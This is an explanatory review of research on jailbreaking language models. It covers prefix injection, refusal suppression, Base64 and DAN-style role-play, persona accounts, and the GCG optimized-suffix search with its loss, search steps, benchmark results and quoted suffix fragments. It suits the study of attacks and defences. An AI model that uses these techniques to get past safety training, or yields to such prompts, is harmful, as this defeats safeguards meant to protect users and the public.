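# Optimized adversarial suffixes and the semantic explanations of jailbreaks

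## What do the semantic explanations of jailbreaks say?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The first jailbreaks to spread widely, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, were worded jailbreaks. They were written in ordinary language, often at great length, and asked the model to play a lawless character or to follow certain rules when answering. Optimized suffixes appeared in 2023. An optimized suffix is a string of tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) that is found by an automated search and that an attacker appends to a request. It looks like gibberish but makes models comply, and some suffixes also work on closed commercial models that were not used in the search.

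A semantic explanation of a jailbreak attributes its effect to what the prompt means to a competent reader. Someone who knows the language or code it is written in can work out what the prompt asks for or what situation it sets up, and see from that why a model would go along. Experiments can test such an explanation. If it is right, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning should leave the effect roughly intact, and a small edit that changes the meaning should spoil it. By the middle of 2023, researchers and forum writers had several semantic explanations. These fit jailbreaks written in words rather well, but it is much less clear whether they can fit a string with no apparent meaning.

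### Training, refusal and the chat format

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, a neural network learns from an enormous collection of text to predict the next token, which is a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that might follow. To produce text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. A chatbot writes everything this way, so each new token depends partly on what the chatbot has already written.

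A model fresh from pretraining continues documents and has no special tendency to answer requests. Post-training gives it that tendency. Developers supply dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust the network so that helpful replies become more probable and harmful ones less so. The safety part of this training makes a refusal the likely reply to, say, a request for help with a crime. A refusal is therefore one more piece of probable text, and a change of context can make it improbable. (Companies also run separate filters over inputs and outputs, but the explanations below concern the model's own refusals.)

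The model receives the whole dialogue as a single sequence, in which fixed markers called chat template tokens separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The last of these markers come just before the reply, and an optimized suffix sits right before them, at the end of the user's turn. In a small experiment that suggests how much the markers matter, three Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). The model continued with lines of code instead of a poem, as if the sentence were in a programming notebook file.

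### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July 2023) tried to explain why jailbreaks work, at a time when most people were just collecting them. It proposed that safety training fails in two ways.

The first explanation is competing objectives. Training pushes a chatbot to continue text fluently, follow instructions and be safe. These objectives agree on most requests. A jailbreak of this type is a prompt that makes them conflict, so that the model either complies or gives a reply that the rest of its training made very unlikely.

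Their main example is prefix injection. The attacker asks a forbidden question, such as which tools one needs to cut down a stop sign, and tells the model to begin its answer with a phrase like "Absolutely! Here's". Wei and colleagues suggest that this works in two steps. First, the model writes the opening, because the instruction to do so is harmless and post-training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. Then the model goes on to answer the question, because it learned in pretraining that text starting with "Absolutely! Here's" is almost never followed by a refusal.

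Refusal suppression relies more on instructions. The attacker tells the model not to apologize, add disclaimers, or use words common in refusals, such as "cannot" and "unfortunately". A model that follows these rules has few ways left to start a refusal, so it starts an answer instead and tends to continue it.

Wei and colleagues ran a control for both attacks, and these controls are the paper's most direct evidence on whether meaning matters. For prefix injection, they kept the prompt's structure but changed the required opening to "Hello!", which a refusal can naturally follow. For refusal suppression, they inverted the rules, so that the prompt told the model to consider apologizing. If the attacks worked because of their length or repetition, or merely because they contained odd instructions, the controls should have succeeded about as often as the originals.

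Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, counting the bare request as one, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful prompts taken or adapted from the two companies' safety testing and labeled every reply by hand. They counted a reply as a success if it addressed the forbidden request, whatever the quality of the reply. The table gives some of the resulting success rates.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
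|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Same, with "Hello!" as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Same, with the rules inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Base64, input and output | 34% | 38% |
| AIM, a popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Strongest combination of methods | 94% | 81% |
| At least one attack succeeds | 100% | 100% |

The gap between 22% and 6% is seven successes against two, out of 32 prompts on one model. Prefix injection never worked on Claude v1.3, so the comparison there is uninformative. The refusal suppression result is firmer, with eight successes against none on GPT-4 and five against none on Claude. Together, the controls are decent evidence that the content of these instructions matters. They are weaker evidence about the mechanism, as the authors acknowledge. Neither company had released its model's weights, so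 the evidence about what happens inside the models was indirect.

Wei and colleagues also tried the three best attacks on 317 further prompts, which GPT-4 had generated and which the team did not look at until the data were in. The strongest combination succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude v1.3. The paper's headline success rate of over 96% counts a prompt as a success if any one of several attacks works on it. These results date from spring 2023 and both models are long obsolete, but the scores are of interest here for what they suggest about causes.

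To explain the conflict, Wei and colleagues point to how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4. The training objective rewarded replies that human graders preferred. It also penalized drifting from the pretrained model's probabilities (as measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ) and rewarded continuing to predict pretraining text well. So even during safety training, the optimization trades safety off against fluent continuation. A larger model trained on the same objective would have the same trade-off.

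### Mismatched generalization

The second failure mode, mismatched generalization, does not require a conflict. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms where it was never trained to refuse. When a prompt takes one of those forms, the model answers it instead of refusing.

The standard demonstration uses Base64, a common scheme for writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols, which most people can't read. Pretraining included enough Base64 for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 to decode it and follow the instructions inside, but their safety training probably contained few or no harmful requests in that form. Encoding the request and asking for an encoded reply worked on about a third of the prompts. Encoding the request alone worked on only 9% with GPT-4 and on none with Claude, so the form of the reply evidently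 matters too. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the opening of an encoded reply doesn't steer the model toward refusal the way a plain English opening would.

Base64 succeeded on 3% of prompts with the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 91% of the replies were unclear, mostly because the model could not interpret the input. This is consistent with the attack depending on the model being able to understand the message, and it led Wei and colleagues to warn that more capable models will have more vulnerabilities of this kind.

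Mismatched generalization is only partly a semantic explanation. The model's answer depends on what the encoded text means, but the model fails to refuse because of the text's unusual form. The encoding adds no reason to comply. This distinction matters for optimized suffixes, which are also unusual in form.

### The persona account

Another explanation starts from the many speakers, real and invented, whose words make up pretraining text. To predict how a text continues, a model has to predict how its speaker would continue, and a model that does this well can write in the voice of a physicist, a con man or a talking wolf. Marks and colleagues don't claim this idea as their own and trace it to writings from 2022. On the persona account, a model simulates characters, post-training favors one called the Assistant, and a jailbreak brings out a different one.

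Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect*, applied this to jailbreaks in a forum essay from March 2023. The essay builds on what forum writers called Simulator Theory. At any moment, many characters could be the one speaking, and the model's output blends what they would each say. The prompt shifts the blend in a roughly Bayesian way:

P(character | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | character) × P(character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that post-training leaves the odds at 99 to 1 that the speaker is someone who refuses harmful requests. The user then writes something that is a thousand times as likely to precede a rule-breaker's lines as a polite assistant's. The odds are now about 10 to 1 in favor of the rule-breaker, and the model replies in that voice.

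Nardo added that training a model toward a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out, because rules often appear in texts where somebody breaks them, and stories with a hero usually have a matching villain. (Waluigi is the crooked counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games.) Nardo therefore advised jailbreakers to address the chatbot the way people in fiction address a rebel, for instance by revealing that they have come to set it free, rather than try to trick the well-behaved character.

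The best-known example is DAN ("Do Anything Now"). According to Neowin's *ChatGPT Reddit users create DAN*, Reddit users first created it in December 2022 by telling ChatGPT to act as another chatbot that gives the answers ChatGPT withholds. In The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), a college student asks for an opinion of Adolf Hitler. ChatGPT would normally have sidestepped the question, but in the role of DAN it gives an opinion. Nardo considered DAN the perfect inverse of the character OpenAI had trained.

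Nardo's evidence was thin: a role-play prompt written on this principle and tried the same day, and transcripts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot turning rude and staying rude. Readers disputed the essay's boldest claim, that any chatbot will collapse into its bad twin if the conversation runs long enough. One imagined a good character who always outputs A and a bad one who outputs A half the time and B otherwise. If the two start equally likely, every A doubles the odds in favor of the good one, and the chance of ever seeing a B levels off at 50%. Others replied that models have limited memory and so lose the accumulated evidence. Nardo eventually granted that the collapse is not inevitable. The explanation of jailbreaks requires only the Bayesian step, that a prompt can change who is probably speaking, so this concession doesn't undermine it.

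Marks and colleagues gave the most careful version of the account in *The persona selection model* (February 2026). In their formal statement, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, and post-training updates that distribution, with each training dialogue serving as evidence about what the Assistant is like. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further. One predicts a reply by asking what the Assistant would do, according to the model's picture of the Assistant. This version does not require a second, named character. In many-shot jailbreaks, for example, the attacker fills the prompt with sample dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the paper interprets those samples as overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. The paper leaves open how much of a chatbot's behavior the account covers.

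The best direct evidence on role-play prompts comes from models' internal activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) act out up to 275 roles, recorded their activations, and subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the ordinary Assistant. The difference is a direction in activation space that roughly measures how Assistant-like the model currently is. The researchers then ran 1,100 jailbreaks that told the models to adopt a persona likely to comply. The share of questions that got harmful answers rose from between 0.5% and 4.5% without the persona to between 65.3% and 88.5% with it.

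Pushing the activations toward the Assistant end significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers. The models mostly still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer rather than refusing. Lu and colleagues also tried intervening only when the activations strayed outside their usual range, which cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of ability. Distance from the Assistant does not fully explain harmfulness, since "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from it but the demon gave more harmful answers. These results are good evidence that persona prompts work by changing the persona. Every prompt in the test was a persona prompt, so the results don't show whether anything similar happens with Base64 or an injected opening.

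### Which strings should work?

The explanations overlap. Wei and colleagues explain DAN without referring to characters: the prompt is a dense set of instructions, and it is a form of prefix injection because it asks for replies that begin with "[DAN]:". Marks and colleagues discuss prefilling, in which someone writes the first words of the model's reply and lets it continue. They observe that after a helpful opening, the Assistant can stay consistent only by helping. This is nearly the same as the second step of prefix injection, described in terms of a character. But role-play does seem to be separable from the rest. AIM, a role-play prompt, succeeded on three quarters of the prompts with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Claude was still vulnerable to refusal suppression and Base64.

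Later findings about DAN-style prompts also fit a semantic reading. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts, averaging 555 tokens, that users had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. On the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, 71% of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time, so OpenAI had clearly done something about them. Yet when Shen and colleagues paraphrased the most effective prompts, changing a tenth of the words, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. The defense seems to have relied on specific wording that the attack didn't need.

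Each explanation implies a condition that a new string must meet to work as a jailbreak. If competing objectives are at work, the string must contain an instruction the model can follow, or text after which a refusal would be out of place. It should be possible to find that part and break the attack by editing it, as the "Hello!" edit did. Mismatched generalization implies a weaker condition. The model must still be able to make out the request, and the input must lie outside what safety training covered, but one strange format should work about as well as another if the model handles both equally well. On the persona account, the string must be evidence about the speaker, so it must be more likely to appear before someone who complies than before someone who refuses. A string that is equally likely in both settings, even if it is unlikely in both, should not change the odds that the speaker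 is one who complies.

Wei and colleagues had no reason to think these conditions would be hard to meet. They contrasted jailbreaks with adversarial examples, which are subtly altered inputs that make a model err. They wrote that jailbreaks draw out abilities the model really has and "tend to be human-interpretable in nature." Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that reliably produces optimized suffixes, appeared within weeks. Marks and colleagues quote a fragment of one such suffix, "restored into ten sentence grammar using proper colon", in which it is hard to find an instruction or a character.

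The suffixes may refute the semantic explanations, at least as explanations of jailbreaks in general. If a string that means nothing to the model can jailbreak it as DAN does, then DAN's story and instructions may have mattered less than people assumed. But the strings may only look meaningless. On the hidden-cue hypothesis, a model detects instructions, styles or roles in them that people miss, and the semantic explanations still hold if meaning is judged by what the model can read. On the malfunction hypothesis, which Marks and colleagues favor, a suffix disrupts the model's computation without conveying anything to it. The semantic explanations could then be entirely right about worded jailbreaks, but the suffixes would need a separate explanation.

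## How is a suffix found, and what is it optimized to do?

GCG is designed to produce the same kind of opening in the model's reply as prefix injection, but without a written instruction to begin that way. A program changes the tokens at the end of a request one at a time and keeps changes that make the opening more probable, regardless of whether the resulting string is readable.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* and ran it on two small open chatbots, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Vicuna-7B is a version of Meta's LLaMA trained on replies from ChatGPT. Meta had tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat extensively for safety. The search needs a model's weights, so nobody outside the companies that built ChatGPT and Claude could run it on them.

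### The objective

The attacker adds a 20-token suffix to a request and leaves everything else unchanged, including the chat template tokens that follow. The suffix starts as a placeholder, such as a row of exclamation marks. The attacker also writes a target, an affirmative opening that repeats the request. If the request is for a tutorial on identity theft, the target is "Sure, here is a tutorial on identity theft".

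The search tries to minimize a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's reply starts with the target. For a suffix *s* and a target made of tokens t₁ to t_H,

loss(s) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | request, s) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | request, s, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes this quantity as the model's "surprise" at the target. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and a loss of L nats corresponds to a probability of e^(−L). At 13.8 nats the model would write the opening about once in a million tries, and at 0.69 nats about half the time. Token losses add up, so a ten-token opening reaches a probability of one half only if its tokens have a probability of about 93% each. To measure the loss, the program feeds the model the request, suffix and target together and reads off the probability of each target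 token given the text before it, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

Zou and colleagues considered other targets. One was a complete harmful answer, but a request has many possible answers, the model may be more likely to give a different one, and the suffix would be specific to that request. Another was "Sure" alone. Earlier work had found that targeting the first token was often sufficient when the attacker could alter an image given to the model. In text, however, a suffix can make "Sure" likely by changing the subject. In their example, the suffix tells the model to never mind and tell a joke, and the model might well reply "Sure" and tell one. A target that repeats the request rules this out.

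This choice of target limits the malfunction hypothesis. A suffix that scrambled the model's processing of the whole prompt would have a high loss, because the model could no longer predict the words "a tutorial on identity theft". A successful suffix may disrupt something else, but it has to leave the model's processing of the request mostly intact.

The objective covers only the opening of the reply. Zou and colleagues expected that a model would go on to answer once it had written that opening, much as in the second step of prefix injection.

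### One step of the search

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. GCG searches among them by swapping whole tokens, because a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel in an image can be made slightly brighter. Any given suffix has 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 single swaps, and measuring the exact effect of each would take a separate run of the model.

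Gradients instead give an estimate that takes little computation. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. *ADAPT* (2026) explains that looking up an embedding is equivalent to multiplying a table by a vector with a one in the entry for the current token and zeros everywhere else. The multiplication also works with fractions, so we can compute how fast the loss would change if the entry for another token rose slightly above zero. A single backward pass through the network gives these rates for all 640,000 swaps. If g(b) is the rate for token b at some position, replacing the current token a with b changes the loss by roughly g(b) − g(a). Since g(a) is the same for every replacement at that position, we can rank the replacements by g(b) alone, with the most negative first.

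The estimate is rough. It gives the slope at the starting point, while a real swap takes one entry all the way from zero to one and another from one to zero. Zou and colleagues call these gradients "highly noisy" and use them only to draw up a shortlist. One step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradients and list the 256 most promising tokens for each of the 20 positions, which makes 5,120 swaps.
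2. Build 512 trial suffixes. For each one, pick a position at random and put in a random token from that position's list.
3. Run the model on every trial suffix and compute its exact loss.
4. Keep the trial with the lowest loss and start again from there.

The 512 trials in each step cover at most a tenth of the shortlist and less than 0.1% of all single swaps. A full search of 500 steps makes 256,000 trials, fewer than it would take to test every single swap from the starting suffix. Each step keeps its best trial even if the loss is higher than the current suffix's, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. Later steps can also replace tokens that earlier steps put in.

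The search works on tokens but a user types text, and the text for a sequence of tokens doesn't always split back into the same tokens. According to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), GCG discards candidates whose text splits into different tokens, unless all of them do. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, followed Zou and colleagues in restricting the search to ASCII characters (roughly, unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation), partly because this makes such mismatches rarer.

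### What came before

Most of these parts are older than chatbots. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the same gradient estimate to find the single-character change that would most mislead a text classifier. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto made a classifier that had labeled it world news 95% confident that it was science and technology. People could still read the altered sentences. Swapping whole words can change what a review says, as when "good" becomes "bad", so Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech. Under these rules, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

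In 2019, Wallace and colleagues dropped the requirement that the text make sense and searched for short phrases that would mislead a model when placed before any input. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes the nonsensical look of the longer phrases to the algorithm updating each token separately.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) built on that search, using gradients to shortlist swaps and then measuring the effect of each one exactly. The aim was to find out what pretrained models know, not to attack them, so the researchers searched for extra words that would get a model to do a task by filling in a blank. For judging film reviews with the model RoBERTa, the best addition was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which gave 91% accuracy, against 85% with the handwritten phrase "this movie was". The string looks like gibberish, although "atmosphere" and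 "dialogue" are words that reviewers use and "totally" often comes before an adjective. RoBERTa had not been trained to refuse anything, so this kind of search can produce odd-looking strings even when there are no safeguards to get past.

Chatbots were harder to attack. In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried two existing methods on Vicuna in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* The methods could choose 30 tokens and had to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The better method, ARCA, succeeded at most 8% of the time. One difficulty was that the attacker can't change the chat template tokens between the attack text and the reply.

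To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues made test problems that they knew had solutions. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, an older and smaller model, output a token with a prior probability of one in a million (the 13.8 nats from above), then tested whether the attacks could find such inputs. ARCA solved 11% of the problems, and only 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. The failed attacks on Vicuna were therefore not evidence that its safety training would hold. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would succeed, and a month later Carlini and Nasr co-wrote the paper that introduced GCG.

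The main difference between GCG and AutoPrompt is that AutoPrompt tries replacements only at a single position chosen in advance, whereas GCG spreads the same number of trials over all positions. Zou and colleagues call this change "seemingly minor" and were surprised by how much it mattered.

### One suffix for many requests

A suffix optimized for one request might work only for that request. To get a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues optimized one string over 25 requests at once. Each request has its own target opening, and the search minimizes the sum of the losses:

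total loss(s) = loss₁(s) + loss₂(s) + … + loss₂₅(s)

The steps are the same as before, except that the program adds the gradients from the different requests before ranking the tokens. It first limits each gradient to unit length so that no single request dominates. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all those already included, which gave better results than using all 25 from the start. With all 25 included, the 512 trials in each step require 12,800 runs of the model.

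The search can cover several models in the same way, by summing the losses for each request on each model. If the models share a vocabulary, the program can add their gradients directly. Zou and colleagues did this with the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and in one run also with two versions of Guanaco, another open chatbot, to find suffixes that would also work on models outside the search.

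### Results on the models attacked directly

To measure success, Zou and colleagues made a benchmark called AdvBench. It has 500 harmful strings, such as threats and false claims, and 500 harmful behaviors, which are requests like the one for a tutorial on identity theft. The team wrote a small number of each by hand and had a chatbot without safety training produce the rest.

The strings are the stricter test. The user message contains only the optimized tokens, with no request, and the attack succeeds only if the model outputs the string exactly. For the behaviors, a reply counts as a success if it makes a reasonable attempt at the task, which a human sometimes had to judge. The table compares GCG with AutoPrompt, both run with 20 tokens, 500 steps and 512 trials per step.

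| Model and method | Exact strings | Separate suffix for each request | One suffix, the 25 requests used in the search | Same suffix, 100 held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |

Two other methods never produced an exact string and succeeded on at most 11% of the requests. AutoPrompt got Vicuna to comply about as often as GCG did, so the older technique was good enough for a lightly defended model. GCG did better on Llama-2 and at producing the exact strings.

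Oddly, on Llama-2 one shared suffix worked on 84% of requests that weren't used to find it, while suffixes optimized for individual requests worked on only 56%, probably because the separate searches often got stuck. Suffixes that would have worked probably existed for many of the failed requests, but the searches didn't find them in 500 steps. As in Carlini and colleagues' work, a failed search is poor evidence that a model is robust. Since the shared suffix works on requests that played no part in the search, its effect can't depend on the details of any one request. It could be acting as a general instruction about how to reply, or exploiting a general fault in how the model decides to refuse.

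However, the held-out requests were fairly similar to the others. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports that 24 of the 520 instructions in AdvBench mention a bomb, and many of those 24 are nearly identical. Some AdvBench requests are also not very dangerous. For *HarmBench* (2024), a later benchmark, one author tried to carry out 20 AdvBench behaviors with ten minutes of Google searching and succeeded with half of them.

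Scoring is another weak point in this literature. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that the usual methods rate jailbreaks as much more effective than human judges do. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested GCG on AdvBench requests with a very small Qwen model. Its success rate was 93% when they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 63% when GPT-4o judged whether the replies were actually harmful.

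The 2023 results still hold up reasonably well. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) repeated the attack, optimizing a separate suffix for each of 100 AdvBench requests and using GPT-4 as the judge. The attack succeeded on 91% of requests with Vicuna and 40% with Llama-2. On other open models of about the same size, the success rate ranged from 11% (DeepSeek) to 94% (Mistral). They also optimized prefixes, which go before the request. These did worse than suffixes on four of the five models, though often not by much, and better on Qwen2.5 (60% against 45%). An optimized string evidently doesn't need to be next to the chat template tokens to work.

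GCG remains a standard test. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, ran it for only 150 steps and succeeded on 28% of requests with a system built on Llama 3 8B, and on 44% to 54% with one built on Llama 2 7B. Tan and colleagues had a 4% success rate against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Their search made 20,000 trials, compared with 256,000 in the original, so the result is weak evidence about whether working suffixes exist for that model. They take the low rate as a sign that larger models resist the attack better, but the models they compared differ in much more than size.

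### Readable text and the loss

The loss measures only the probability of the target and has no term that rewards or penalizes fluent text. Changing the loss lets the same search serve quite different purposes. Geiping and colleagues used it to make Llama-2 output a fixed series of random numbers every time, and *The Safety Operator* (2026) uses it to find tokens that change how strongly a model acts on a safety instruction when added to it.

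Nothing in the loss constrains fluency, so a suffix can be gibberish, but it doesn't have to be. If a plain English instruction to begin with "Sure, here is" made the target more probable than any other suffix of that length, the search could find it. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) concludes from the missing constraint that the suffixes have no concrete meaning, but this doesn't follow. Finding out whether finished suffixes contain readable text requires looking at them.

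Finding a gibberish suffix is only weak evidence for the malfunction hypothesis, because the search would be expected to produce gibberish even if the model responds strongly to meaning. Nearly all of the 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes are gibberish, and a search that changes one token at a time can reach a sentence only through half-formed versions of it, each of which has to compete with 511 other trials. A readable phrase that bears on the task is harder to attribute to chance, so finding one would be better evidence that the model was responding to what the phrase says.

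## Can the suffixes be read?

Some suffixes are partly readable. In a passage headed "Are the attacks meaningful?", Zou and colleagues quote part of one that includes the words "please reiterate the first sentence by putting Sure". The search produced these words from an arbitrary starting string, and they come close to stating the search's objective.

Beside it they print a piece of another suffix, "restored into one sentence grammar using proper colon", which is almost the same as the fragment that Marks and colleagues quote. This piece is much harder to interpret. With effort, a reader can still find some meaning in it, because the target opening is a single sentence and a reply that starts "Sure, here is a tutorial" often reaches a colon before the tutorial begins. But anyone who knows what a string does can find such a reading, and might find one just as easily in a string that has no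 effect.

Zou and colleagues also report that suffixes optimized over more requests and more models tend to have more discernible structure. A plausible reason is that different models share a language but not the quirks of their weights, so a token that exploits one model's quirk won't lower the loss on the others, whereas a meaningful word might. However, Zou and colleagues call the observation anecdotal and give no counts, and they withheld the full strings to limit harm.

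If a suffix works because it contains a readable instruction, the same instruction in plain English should work too. Zou and colleagues took 388 requests and added an instruction to start with "Sure here's" to each. GPT-3.5 then complied with 6% of them and GPT-4 with 13%, up from 2% and 8% for the bare requests. The better of two suffixes optimized on Vicuna succeeded on about 34% of the requests with each model. So these suffixes did something that the plain instruction didn't. A defender of the hidden-cue hypothesis could answer that safety training had taught the models to resist the instruction's usual wording but not a garbled one.

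### Translating suffixes into English

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Chaos*, give better examples of a model reading a suffix, because the suffix's content appears in the replies. One suffix, optimized on Llama-2-13B-Chat, contains "THEN explain Scotland!" among scraps of code. In reply to two unrelated harmful requests, the model began with "Sure", repeated the request and wrote that an explanation of Scotland would follow its answer. Another suffix, optimized on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, includes the words "straightforward" and "indifferent" and the fragment "sarcast". That model wrote that its answers would be straightforward, indifferent and slightly sarcastic. In one case, it also wrote that it would answer in the voice of a person named in the suffix.

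The models evidently picked out these fragments and followed them, but the replies don't show whether the fragments contributed to the models' compliance with the harmful requests. Li and colleagues suggest that the request about Scotland draws attention away from the harmful one. But other tokens may have stopped the model from refusing, and once it was following instructions, it may have followed the one about Scotland as well.

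Li and colleagues then built an attack based on the assumption that the meaning matters. They optimized suffixes on an open model with a variant of GCG and had the same model translate them. The model first interprets the suffix, then uses that interpretation to rewrite the request and suffix together as a paragraph of ordinary English. It writes ten versions, and the attacker tries up to ten on the target.

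The translations succeeded as jailbreaks on an average of 81.8% of HarmBench requests across seven closed models from the GPT and Claude 3 families. With Llama-3.1-8B as the translator, they beat the untranslated suffixes by 45.5 percentage points on OpenAI's models. The translations also read like normal text. Their average perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, was about 14, compared with about 2,000 for the originals. In the units used for the GCG loss, that is 2.6 nats per token instead of 7.6.

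The translator may not have found out what the suffixes mean. It is given the harmful request and the opening that the attacker wants, and is told that the suffix turns a refusal into that opening. It is also invited to correct typos and use its imagination. A capable model could write a good jailbreak from this information without looking at the suffix, and models do write jailbreaks from scratch in earlier attacks that Li and colleagues use as comparisons. The translations also set the tone, style and structure of the answer. Li and colleagues remark that, "somewhat coincidentally", earlier work had already found some of these devices effective, but the overlap is less surprising if the translator was simply writing a jailbreak.

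One could measure how much the suffix contributes by giving the translator a random string, making the same claim about what it does, and testing the resulting prompts in the same way. If these prompts succeeded about as often, the high success rate would be evidence of the translator's skill but not of anything in the suffixes. If the prompts made from real suffixes did clearly better, the suffixes would have to contain something useful that the translator could detect.

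### Suffixes that impose a style

Another approach is to find a suffix that conveys a known, harmless message, then test whether it also works as a jailbreak. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with two styles of answer. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat rewrite the answers to 1,000 harmless prompts as poems or as numbered points, and used GPT-4 to remove anything harmful or badly written. For each style, they then searched for one suffix that would make a model give the styled answer to any of the prompts.

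Their search differs from GCG. It treats the suffix as a series of embedding vectors and adjusts them a little at a time to lower

loss(s) = average of −log p(styled answer | prompt, s) + λ × (distance of s from real tokens)

With λ set to 10, the vectors stay near those of real tokens, and every ten steps the program replaces each vector with its nearest token, producing a string that someone could type. With λ set to zero, the vectors are unconstrained, and the result doesn't correspond to any text. Neither version involves a harmful request or optimizes for an affirmative opening.

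Zhao and colleagues added the finished suffixes to 500 other harmless prompts to see whether the style carried over. They also added them to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's ratings. Manual style ratings were similar.

| Suffix | Llama-2-7B: style imposed on harmless prompts | Llama-2-7B: attack success rate | Mistral-7B: style imposed on harmless prompts | Mistral-7B: attack success rate |
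|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, real tokens | 88.4% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Numbered points, real tokens | 87.0% | 67.8% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Poem, free vectors | 96.4% | 3.8% | 94.4% | 89.0% |
| Numbered points, free vectors | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

On Llama-2, the two token suffixes imposed their styles about equally often, but only the one for numbered points was a jailbreak. This counts against a simple version of the malfunction hypothesis, on which any sufficiently strange and strong string breaks the refusal. The poem suffix was also optimized, and Llama-2 followed it on harmless prompts but still refused every harmful request, so what the suffix conveys seems to matter. Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast on Llama-3-8B using free vectors (93.6% for points and 5.4% for poems).

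This is only a guess, but numbered points may be dangerous because answers to harmful requests are often lists of steps and refusals rarely open with "1.", whereas a model can easily decline in verse. Poems also worked on Mistral-7B, however. Zhao and colleagues describe that model as weakly aligned and give no success rate for requests without the suffix, so it's unclear how much of the 66.8% success rate is due to the suffix.

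The experiment has two gaps. The table's main contrast is between only one suffix of each kind, the best that the search produced, although each was tested on 520 requests. Zhao and colleagues also report no test of a plain English request to answer in numbered points. If Llama-2 would still refuse harmful requests with that instruction attached, as seems likely given its extensive safety training, then the suffix must have some effect beyond specifying a format.

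A third experiment, which used no suffix at test time, gives some support for the role of format. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 1,000 harmless prompts with answers in one style, then sent them the bare harmful requests. GPT-4o complied with 72.7% of these after training on numbered points, 4.9% after poems, and 0.5% after ordinary harmless answers. The ordering is the same as with the suffixes. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so this doesn't prove that the suffix for numbered points acts through the format, but it makes that explanation more credible.

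Zhao and colleagues also extracted suffixes from 1,000 harmful requests with compliant answers and added them to harmless prompts to see their other effects. One suffix made Llama-2 answer as if writing a program in BASIC, an old programming language, so a prompt asking for three health tips produced numbered lines of PRINT and INPUT commands. Another made the model repeat itself. These two suffixes each produced their style in the answers to between 54% and 63% of harmless prompts, and each jailbroke the model on about 90% of harmful requests.

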